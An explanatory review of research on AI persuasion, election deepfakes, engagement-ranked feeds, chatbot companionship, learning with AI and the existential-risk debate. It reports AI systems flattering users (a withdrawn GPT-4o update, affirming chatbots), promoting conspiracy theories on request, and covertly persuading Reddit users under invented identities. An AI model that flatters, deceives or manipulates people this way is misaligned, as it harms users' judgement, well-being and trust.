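*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on new conspiracy theories. One experiment ran within 11 days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and another about a week after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief fell by about 7 points more than in a control group, and by about 6 points more than among people who read a list of known facts. Almost nothing was known about Trump's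 attacker, so the model relied less on evidence and more on reminding people how little was known. It is unclear whether this protects people against the next theory. Participants in the first experiment were less inclined to suspect a cover-up after a second attempt on Trump, but those in the Kirk experiment were no less suspicious than others after a later attack on a church.

AI can also strengthen people's belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favor. The ordinary version promoted the theories just as readily and was nearly as effective.

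However, a second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting level. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds, and the newer GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracies. So true claims have no reliable advantage over false ones in these conversations, but AI companies can give them one. But the companies' safeguards can't stop someone who runs their own model. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues made a small model that anyone can download as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o by having a second model pick its most persuasive replies.

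### From opinions to actions

People who change their opinion in a survey don't necessarily act differently. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required entering a name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

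The strategies that changed opinions most were different from those that produced the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. The strategies changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, but increased signing mainly among those who did. If elections work the same way, AI might do more to get a party's supporters to vote than to win over its opponents.

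AI also increased charitable giving. In the comparison with canvassers, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran experiments during real elections: the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Talking with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates changed people's preferences more than television-style advertisements usually do. But participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it isn't clear whether the effects would be the same in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

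### From 13 points to a fiftieth of a point

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to take part. A campaign has to find people who will talk to its chatbot, so its effect on a whole country is

effect on each person × share that persists × share who see the invitation × share who accept it.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) provides figures for this calculation. In the paper's experiment, a chatbot raised support by about 13 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. About 5 points of that increase remained after five weeks. The researchers then advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people a dollar to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.88 per cent) sent the chatbot at least two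 messages.

Suppose a campaign showed this advertisement to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults. The effect on the whole adult population would be

13 × 0.385 × 0.5 × 0.0088 = 0.022 percentage points.

That is about 57,000 people, or one adult in 4,500. If they were spread evenly across the country, roughly 1,000 would live in Wisconsin, which Joe Biden won by about 21,000 votes in 2020. An opposing campaign could also run its own chatbot and cancel out some of the effect.

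At the prices the researchers paid, the whole effort would cost about $4 million, very little for a national campaign. The main obstacle is finding people who want to talk. The table shows how much this matters compared with the other factors.

| Scenario | Immediate effect | Share that persists | Share of people who talk to the AI | National effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advertisement, shown to half of adults | 13 points | 38% | 0.44% | 0.02 points |
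| The same, with AI twice as persuasive | 26 points | 38% | 0.44% | 0.04 points |
| The same as the first, but five to ten months later | 13 points | 15% | 0.44% | 0.01 points |
| A biased assistant that a fifth of voters consult | 13 points | 38% | 20% | 1 point |

The last row comes from a survey of American voters reported in The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026). One in five planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, though only 1 per cent considered it their most credible source of election information. A one-point shift in the vote could decide a close election.

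This scenario is deliberately extreme. People who look up a candidate's record don't usually stay for a long argument, voters use several competing assistants, and journalists would probably notice if one of them campaigned openly. Milder bias would be harder to notice but would have less effect. Even so, the table suggests that a company whose assistant already has millions of users could have far more influence than a campaign with its own chatbot. Campaigns have noticed this. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," said Eric Wilson, who runs a conservative campaign-technology group.

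### Elections from 2024 to the 2026 midterms

Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI, were much less common in the 2024 elections than many commentators had expected. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes that *WIRED* magazine had collected. They found that half weren't meant to deceive anyone, and that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation that its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections.

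The best-known attack came in January 2024, when thousands of New Hampshire Democrats received calls in which a clone of Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Biden won it easily even though his name wasn't on the ballot. In October 2024 OpenAI said it had disrupted more than twenty deceptive operations that year and hadn't seen any of them build a large audience using its models. The most serious case of 2024 was in Romania, where the constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December after intelligence reports described a coordinated TikTok campaign. The campaign made little use of deepfakes and relied mainly on networks of accounts and paid influencers.

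By the American midterms of November 2026, AI had become an ordinary campaign tool. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, according to The Standard. The figure for the 2024 election cycle was $50,000.

Some of these advertisements came from the parties. The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes one by the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee, in which a deepfake of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, reads posts that Talarico wrote years earlier. The words "AI generated" appear in small type in a corner. Another, by a Republican campaign in Georgia, shows Senator Jon Ossoff saying that he has only seen a farm on Instagram, which he never said.

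Political strategists and experts told Reuters that these advertisements appear to work, but their opinion is weak evidence because an earlier study, which Chen and colleagues cite, found that political practitioners are poor at predicting which messages persuade the public. Election results can't show whether the advertisements worked either, because campaigns don't choose at random where to advertise. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar voters who did and didn't see the same deepfake.

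### Are the fears overblown?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown because demand limits misinformation more than supply does. False stories were already plentiful and easy to produce before generative AI, yet most people saw few of them because they preferred mainstream sources. A small group consumed most of them, largely because its members already distrusted institutions. Producing more false stories would mostly give this group more to choose from.

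They also doubted that better fakes would matter much, because crude fakes and real photographs with false captions already work. Personalised messages would still have to reach people and hold their attention, and political advertising usually has small effects.

The 2024 elections fit this argument well, as does the difficulty Chen and colleagues had in finding people to talk to their chatbot. Most of the evidence on personalisation also supports it. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that GPT-4's tailored messages were no more persuasive than its generic ones. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in the United States. A 2025 study of online debates by Francesco Salvi and colleagues is an exception. When GPT-4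 had basic facts about the person it was trying to persuade, it beat human opponents in 64 per cent of the cases where the two sides weren't equally persuasive.

Conversation is a bigger problem for the argument than personalisation. Argyle and colleagues didn't find interactive messages clearly more persuasive, but the much larger British experiments did. People also already use chatbots for their own purposes. A voter who asks one about a candidate isn't looking for misinformation, so a lack of demand for it won't protect her if the answer is wrong.

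AI personas might also avoid the problem of recruiting an audience, because they could join online communities where people are already talking instead of persuading them to start a conversation with a chatbot. In January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warned in *Science* that "swarms" of AI-run accounts, each with a lasting identity and a memory, could join such communities and together make a fringe opinion look popular.

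The closest thing to a test of an AI swarm is an experiment that University of Zurich researchers secretly ran on Reddit. Their AI accounts posted more than 1,000 comments in a forum where people invite others to change their minds, sometimes under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor. A draft paper claimed that the accounts were three to six times as likely as people to succeed. The result was never peer reviewed, because the researchers dropped plans to publish after protests in 2025, and it may not apply to people who haven't asked for counterarguments. The evidence that someone could build a swarm is much stronger than the evidence that a swarm could change a country's opinion.

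Some political AI content is openly artificial. The cognitive scientist Michał Klincewicz and colleagues coined the word "slopaganda" in 2025 for AI content designed to manipulate political beliefs. During the 2026 Iran war, an Iranian group called Explosive Media made videos in the style of Lego films that mocked President Trump, and they gained millions of views within a month. The videos were obviously not real footage, so fact-checkers had little to correct. They show that propagandists can now make entertaining films quickly and cheaply, and that people will watch them. But view counts don't show whether the videos changed any opinions, and many viewers may have shared them because they already agreed.

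### When true evidence looks fake

Fakes can also do harm without fooling anyone. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit liars get from calling real evidence fake once fakes are common. In August 2024, for example, Trump claimed a photograph of a large crowd at one of Kamala Harris's rallies was AI-generated. The crowd was real, and journalists there had filmed it.

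Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this strategy in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw reports of real political scandals, and some then saw the politician falsely dismiss the story as misinformation. The denial won the politician more support than silence or an apology when the report was written, but had little or no effect when it was a video. The researchers gathered their data before anyone could generate a convincing video from a typed description, so denials of video evidence may work better now.

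Warnings about fakes can make people distrust real content. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found in 2022 that warning people about deepfakes didn't help them spot one but made them more likely to disbelieve real videos. Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" made people less likely to believe it, whether it was true or false, and even when a person had written it. Labelling it "false" had about three times the effect. So labels for AI content, which many governments favour, may slightly reduce belief in accurate reports.

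News organisations can make this worse by passing on fakes. In early 2026 a Border Patrol agent shot and killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. According to Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool ahead*, mainstream news media and at least one American lawmaker then circulated an AI-generated picture that supposedly showed the killing. An official who wants to dismiss a genuine photograph can now point to cases like this one.

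People can trust the news less and still read more of it. In a 2025 study, Filipe Campante, Ruben Durante and colleagues worked with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which showed some of its readers how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. Those readers trusted the news slightly less, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself, but their daily visits to its website rose by 2.5 per cent. Five months later, they were less likely to have cancelled their subscriptions. Fear of fakes may therefore make a careful newspaper more valuable to its existing readers, but the study can't show whether it would attract new ones.

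## Do AI feeds and chatbots capture attention, and what harm follows?

Social media companies and the makers of popular chatbots already have an audience, unlike a campaign with its own chatbot, and they use AI to keep it. This is attention capture only if people spend more time on these products than they would choose on reflection. Whether the extra time harms them is a separate question.

### How a feed decides what comes next

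A social media feed has to choose from thousands of posts or videos each time someone opens the app. Slightly simplified, it works like this:

1. A model predicts how likely this viewer is to like each post, reply to it, share it or watch it to the end. Some systems also predict whether the viewer will come back the next day.
2. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results.
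3. It shows the posts with the highest scores first.
4. It records what the viewer does, and engineers use those responses to train the next version of the model.

In 2023 Twitter, now X, published the weights it used to rank posts, including 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Suppose a joke has a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, while an insult has a 2 per cent chance of a like and a 5 per cent chance of a reply. The joke scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.185, and the insult scores 0.5 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.05 = 0.685. The insult ranks higher even though far fewer people like it. Twitter also subtracted a large amount from the scores of posts that people were likely to report, but most annoyed readers don't report anything.

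The system can count only what people do, so it records forty short videos watched in bed as forty successes, even though the viewer may wish the next morning that she had slept. In 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared what people do with what they say they want by surveying about 800 Twitter users on posts that the ranking system had picked for them and posts they would have seen in chronological order. The ranked feed contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents. Users slightly preferred its posts overall, but not its political posts.

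Economists have also tried to measure how much of their social media use people would rather avoid. In a 2022 experiment with about 2,000 smartphone users, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use. The figure depends on their model of habit and temptation, but it is the closest thing to a direct estimate of attention capture. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. After the payments stopped, those people used Facebook over a fifth less than the control group, which suggests that their old habits were not entirely what they wanted.

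### Taking the ranking away

In 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues tested whether ranked feeds hold people's attention. With Meta's cooperation, they gave some of 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent considerably less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes hardly changed. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that ranking captures attention than that it changes political views.

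Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed the order of posts on X without the company's help. About 1,250 people installed a browser extension that moved posts hostile to political opponents up or down their feeds for ten days. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel colder by about as much. The reordering also affected how angry and sad people felt while using the feed. These effects are modest, but they came from just ten days of reordering existing posts.

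### When the content is made for one viewer

A ranking system can choose only from existing content. Generative AI removes that limit if the content is cheap enough to make. Suppose each view of a video earns a tenth of a cent in advertising. A clip that costs 50 dollars to film then needs 50,000 views to pay for itself. When OpenAI opened its Sora 2 video model to developers in October 2025, it charged ten cents a second, so a ten-second clip cost a dollar and needed 1,000 views. At those prices, a video made for a single viewer would have lost nearly all the money spent on it.

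OpenAI's Sora app, whose feed consisted of AI-generated clips, passed a million downloads within five days of its launch in autumn 2025. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the app. The closure is a reason to doubt that generated feeds have already become irresistible, but it doesn't prove that people tire of them. Generating a video takes far more computing power than recommending an existing one, which may also explain the decision. AI clips have done better inside ordinary feeds, where they compete with human work and the ranking system promotes whichever keeps people watching longer.

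Text is much cheaper to produce, so chatbots already write for one person at a time, and they can also learn from the response. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered people too much. The company said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and that this had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Subscriptions give a company little reason to want endless conversations, because every reply costs money, but advertising, which OpenAI began to test in ChatGPT in early 2026, gives it more reason to want them.

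### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

The largest experiment on whether social media makes people unhappy took place in the six weeks before the 2020 American election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered about a quarter of them $150 to stay off the platform for all six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Before and after, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

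Leaving Facebook improved these answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved them by 0.041. An effect of 0.060 would move a person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. The average psychological treatment, such as a course of mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy, has an effect of 0.27 standard deviations. The Instagram result was not statistically significant by the researchers' own standard after they adjusted for the many outcomes they had tested.

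The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) concluded that the experiment provides little evidence that social media hurts its users, and noted that eight of the 27 authors worked for Meta. Meta's involvement is a reason for care, though the project's terms gave the academics control of the analysis and did not let the company block publication. Reason's conclusion is too strong for the Facebook result, which is very unlikely to be chance. It is closer to say that the experiment found evidence that the average harm is small.

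The experiment also mostly compared one app with others. People who left Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day but cut their total time on apps by only about nine minutes, and those who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps. Noah Castelo and colleagues (2025) blocked all mobile internet on the phones of 467 people for two weeks. Mental health improved by more than in the social media experiments. Performance on a test of sustained attention also improved, by roughly as much as it normally declines over ten years of ageing. Many participants didn't keep the block on throughout, and everyone knew what the study was about.

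### Small averages and the quarrel over teenagers

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s, particularly among girls. The psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski are the best-known sceptics. In 2019 they found in surveys of 355,358 adolescents that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06.

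Haidt and his colleague Jean Twenge reply that the category "digital technology" groups television with Instagram. When they looked only at girls and social media, they found correlations of up to about 0.2, which would explain about 4 per cent of the variation. But correlations of either size could arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. Allcott's team tested the usual non-experimental methods on its own data and found that they erred in unpredictable directions.

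Experiments avoid that problem, but the average effect they measure could come from very different patterns of harm. Each row of the table describes 1,000 invented users who would feel 0.06 standard deviations better on average if they left a platform.

| Who is affected | Effect of leaving | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | +0.06 each | +0.06 |
| 100 people, the rest unaffected | +0.6 each | +0.06 |
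| 200 people harmed by the platform, 300 helped by it | +0.6 for the first group, −0.2 for the second | +0.06 |

Someone who shares Przybylski's view can read the result as the first row, where the effect is too small for anyone to notice. Haidt can read it as the second or third, where the platform seriously harms a minority. Even the effect in the first row isn't negligible in a large population. If well-being follows a bell curve and everyone moves down by 0.06 standard deviations, the share of people more than two standard deviations below the old average rises from about 2.3 to 2.6 per cent, or roughly 3,400 more people per million.

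In the Instagram experiment, women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 standard deviations, while the estimates for the other groups were less than half as large and could have been chance. This fits Haidt's account, but the researchers hadn't planned the comparison, and they found no clear difference between heavier and lighter users. The experiment also included only adults, so it doesn't cover the ages that worry Haidt most. The sceptics also report that age matters. Orben and colleagues reported in 2022 that heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later among girls of about 11 to 13 and boys of about 14 and 15.

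Haidt can also object that a teenager who quits alone still lives among classmates who haven't. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found in 2023 that American students wanted to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram by themselves, but on average would pay to have everyone at their university, including themselves, give it up. An experiment on individuals can't measure the benefit of quitting together. The nearest test comes from Facebook's spread across American colleges in 2004 and 2005, which affected whole campuses at once. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin estimated that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, which is small but larger than the effect of deactivating Facebook in 2020. Facebook did not yet have a news feed when it reached these campuses.

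For comparison, distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 rose by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022, measured on a slightly different scale. Based on the experiments, social media likely does some harm on average, and quite plausibly does more to young women. The experiments don't show that it caused most of that rise, but they can't rule it out either, because they tested only five weeks of abstinence in adults.

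### Company from a chatbot

More people use AI for companionship occasionally than regularly. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, but only 8 per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. Most of these users turned to general assistants such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps. A 2025 study by researchers who included OpenAI staff found that only 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. Users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day at the time, so that share came to nearly 50 million a day.

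Some of these conversations help. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger, and more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. In another experiment, texting daily with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting daily with an AI. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), a diary study of 16 young adults with AI partners, participants reported better moods and new social skills. They also compared the relationship to a drug they couldn't quit, and said it left them less interested in romance with people. The sample is too small to show how common these effects are.

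Chatbots seem less beneficial in longer trials than in a single comforting chat. Kirk's team had 2,028 participants talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to make some versions warm and eager for a relationship and others cool and formal. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet the warm versions made people about six points sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. After a month, the warm versions had not measurably improved people's emotional or social health.

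This pattern nearly fits the definition of attention capture, because people still wanted the conversations after some of the pleasure had faded. The pattern was stronger with moderately warm models than with extremely warm ones, and recent commercial models are already fairly close to the most effective level of warmth. Kirk and colleagues point out that companies usually train models on people's reactions to single conversations, which is when a warm model seems most appealing.

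*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters for three weeks with an AI that affirmed them, was neutral or challenged them, or used no AI. People with the flattering version rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version, but spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. A company that gives people the assistant they pick after a short trial may therefore give them one that makes time with their friends slightly less satisfying.

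### Heavy users, vulnerable users and two weeks without ChatGPT

In the best-known chatbot trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. On average, participants became very slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so either change could have been seasonal.

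*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) found that people who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, even after adjusting for how they had started. Newspapers reported this as the main finding, but it doesn't establish that heavier use caused these changes, because people chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and turned to ChatGPT for that reason. The questions the researchers registered in advance compared voices and conversation topics, and those differences were small.

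Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocking AI assistants in the browsers of 625 regular ChatGPT users for 14 days in one group and one day in the other. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, and the difference was 0.16 standard deviations two weeks after the break ended. People in the 14-day group also socialized more in person, with no detectable change in working hours. Mood and broader well-being didn't measurably improve.

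Surprisingly, 84 per cent of these people used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some said they had gone back to asking relatives for recipes or discussing ideas with colleagues. If losing such conversations had made them lonelier, a useful AI can increase loneliness even if it isn't designed to hold people's attention.

The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The researchers had planned for an effect of at least 0.3, so a trial of this size was likely to detect an effect of 0.10 only if chance exaggerated it. About 86 per cent of the long-break group finished the final survey, compared with 74 per cent of the others, and the long-break group earned far more for complying. People who spent more time on ChatGPT each day did not benefit more from the break, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that loneliness rises with every extra minute of use. However, people who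 had held accounts for longer did benefit more.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) follows users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, for about a year. Sustained companionship with the characters predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users had less contact with other people. But only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and users chose the service themselves, so it may not have caused their lower well-being.

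Trials of ordinary adults can hardly detect harm to the most vulnerable. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is 1.2 million of about 800 million weekly users, but a trial with 2,000 participants would include only about three such people. Most of the 1.2 million may have been in danger before they opened ChatGPT, and some may have got useful help there. A trial's average effect can't show how often a chatbot makes such a crisis worse. Kirk's trial comes closest to identifying a group at risk. Compared with political conversations with a cool version of the AI, emotional conversations with a warm version led one additional person in every 11 to miss the AI more over time while enjoying it less, which is a warning sign but doesn't establish addiction.

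### Practising with AI, then working without it

AI can weaken people's skills without making them unhappy. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues split nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils into three groups for mathematics practice. One group used a version of GPT-4 much like ordinary ChatGPT, another used a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, and a third had only books and notes. The ordinary version improved practice scores by 48 per cent and the tutor version by 127 per cent. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary version scored 17 per cent lower than the group with only books and notes, while the tutor group scored about the same as that group.

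Many pupils had used the ordinary version to get answers, so their practice scores partly measured the AI's work. They also didn't realise they had learned less. This is strong evidence about a few weeks of mathematics, but it doesn't show how years of using AI affect someone's ability to think.

Later experiments support the distinction between getting an answer and getting help. In early 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, working with Anthropic, asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant didn't finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without. Those who asked the AI for explanations tended to score better than those who just had it write the code. In a 2025 trial with 194 Harvard physics students, Gregory Kestin and colleagues found that students learned about twice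 as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from an active-learning class, and in less time.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, got far more publicity with much less evidence. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people as they wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. Activity in different parts of the brain was least connected in the ChatGPT group, but that is to be expected when a machine does part of the work, and it is not evidence of damage. The suggestion that the effect lingers is based on only the 18 people who returned for the final session, in which they switched between using ChatGPT and writing unaided. The ChatGPT group also struggled to quote from essays they had just finished, which is more believable because people rarely remember sentences they didn't write.

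### Juries, settlements and a three-hour reminder

In March 2026, before researchers had settled how much harm social media causes, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently and substantially harmed a woman, then aged 20, who had used them since childhood. Hers was the first of more than 1,500 similar cases to reach trial (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Her lawyers blamed recommendation algorithms, autoplay and constant notifications (The Free Press Journal, 2026, *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial*). Focusing on design helped them avoid a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

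A judge refused in June to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July. The verdict doesn't settle the argument between Haidt and his critics, because the jury decided whether particular companies had harmed one person, and a platform could seriously harm a few users while barely affecting the average user. The jury also saw internal company documents that scientists rarely get, including some about attracting children.

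In August Meta settled with 47 American states for $17 billion, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Other reports include territories and put the total above $18 billion. Meta agreed to change Instagram and Facebook for teenagers but still denies that it designed them to be addictive. In October a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty, but it concerned users' data and hate speech, not compulsive use. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that by the end of that month Meta had also settled with both plaintiffs in the second Los Angeles trial, which left Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as the only defendant.

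Governments elsewhere have acted without waiting for jury verdicts. Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms since December 2025. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendations break European law. Australia's ban could eventually provide better evidence than any deactivation experiment because it applies to whole groups of friends at once, though teenagers who evade it will make its effect harder to measure.

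The law on companion chatbots is less developed. A California law in force since January 2026 requires their operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people injured by a violation sue. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. That reminder might reach a teenager who talks to a character all night, but it would never have reached a typical participant in Fang's trial, where even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day. Also in January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits by families who blamed the service for harm to their children, including the suicide of a 14-year-old boy in Florida. The settlement left open how far a company is liable for what its chatbot writes.

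Regulating one app at a time has a weakness, since people who left Instagram in the 2020 experiment spent the time on other apps. Meta's agreement with the states partly allows for this because, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026), part of it depends on YouTube and TikTok making similar changes, such as limits on daily screen time.

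## How should present harms be weighed against an uncertain arrival?

Laws on infinite scroll and companion chatbots take time to write, and so would laws on superhuman AI. Since 2023, critics of AI's present harms have complained that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from those harms. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A few weeks later, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks.

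### The case that superintelligence is a distraction

That July, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that making extinction a global priority would draw effort away from tackling surveillance, disinformation and AI's effects on workers, because governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. They think work on present harms doesn't hold back work on extinction in the same way, and may even help prevent extinction. They would let some research on extinction continue, but wouldn't give the risk the same priority as climate change or nuclear war.

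O'Sullivan adds that AI companies have a motive to stress catastrophic risk, because a company that claims to be guarding humanity from catastrophe looks indispensable, and ordinary regulation of its products starts to look trivial. He also thinks that money and prestige draw young researchers towards superintelligence and away from present harms.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) gives a different reason for putting urgent harms first, which is that there was still plenty of time to prepare for superintelligence. In July 2025 it found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. That claim is harder to defend now that OpenAI reports that its agents complete nearly half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Limited resources should still go to urgent problems first, but superhuman AI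 may now be one of them.

In 2026 the campaign group ControlAI organised a letter in which British peers, MPs and the Bishop of Hereford warned the prime minister that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, regards this as an elite preoccupation, pointing out that AI hadn't featured in the Ipsos Issues Index, which asks British people to name the country's main problems without prompting them. This is good evidence that few voters worry much about superintelligence. But people who don't mention AI aren't mentioning slop or deepfakes either, so the survey is no reason to rank AI's present harms above its future ones.

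### Five headlines and 10,800 readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether stories about extinction make people care less about present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the headlines would differ only in topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

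The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the smaller rise could easily be chance, given how many hypotheses the researchers tested. In the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

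One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment found a rise of 0.11 points. Its p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so the third experiment gives little support to a distraction effect as large as the one in the second.

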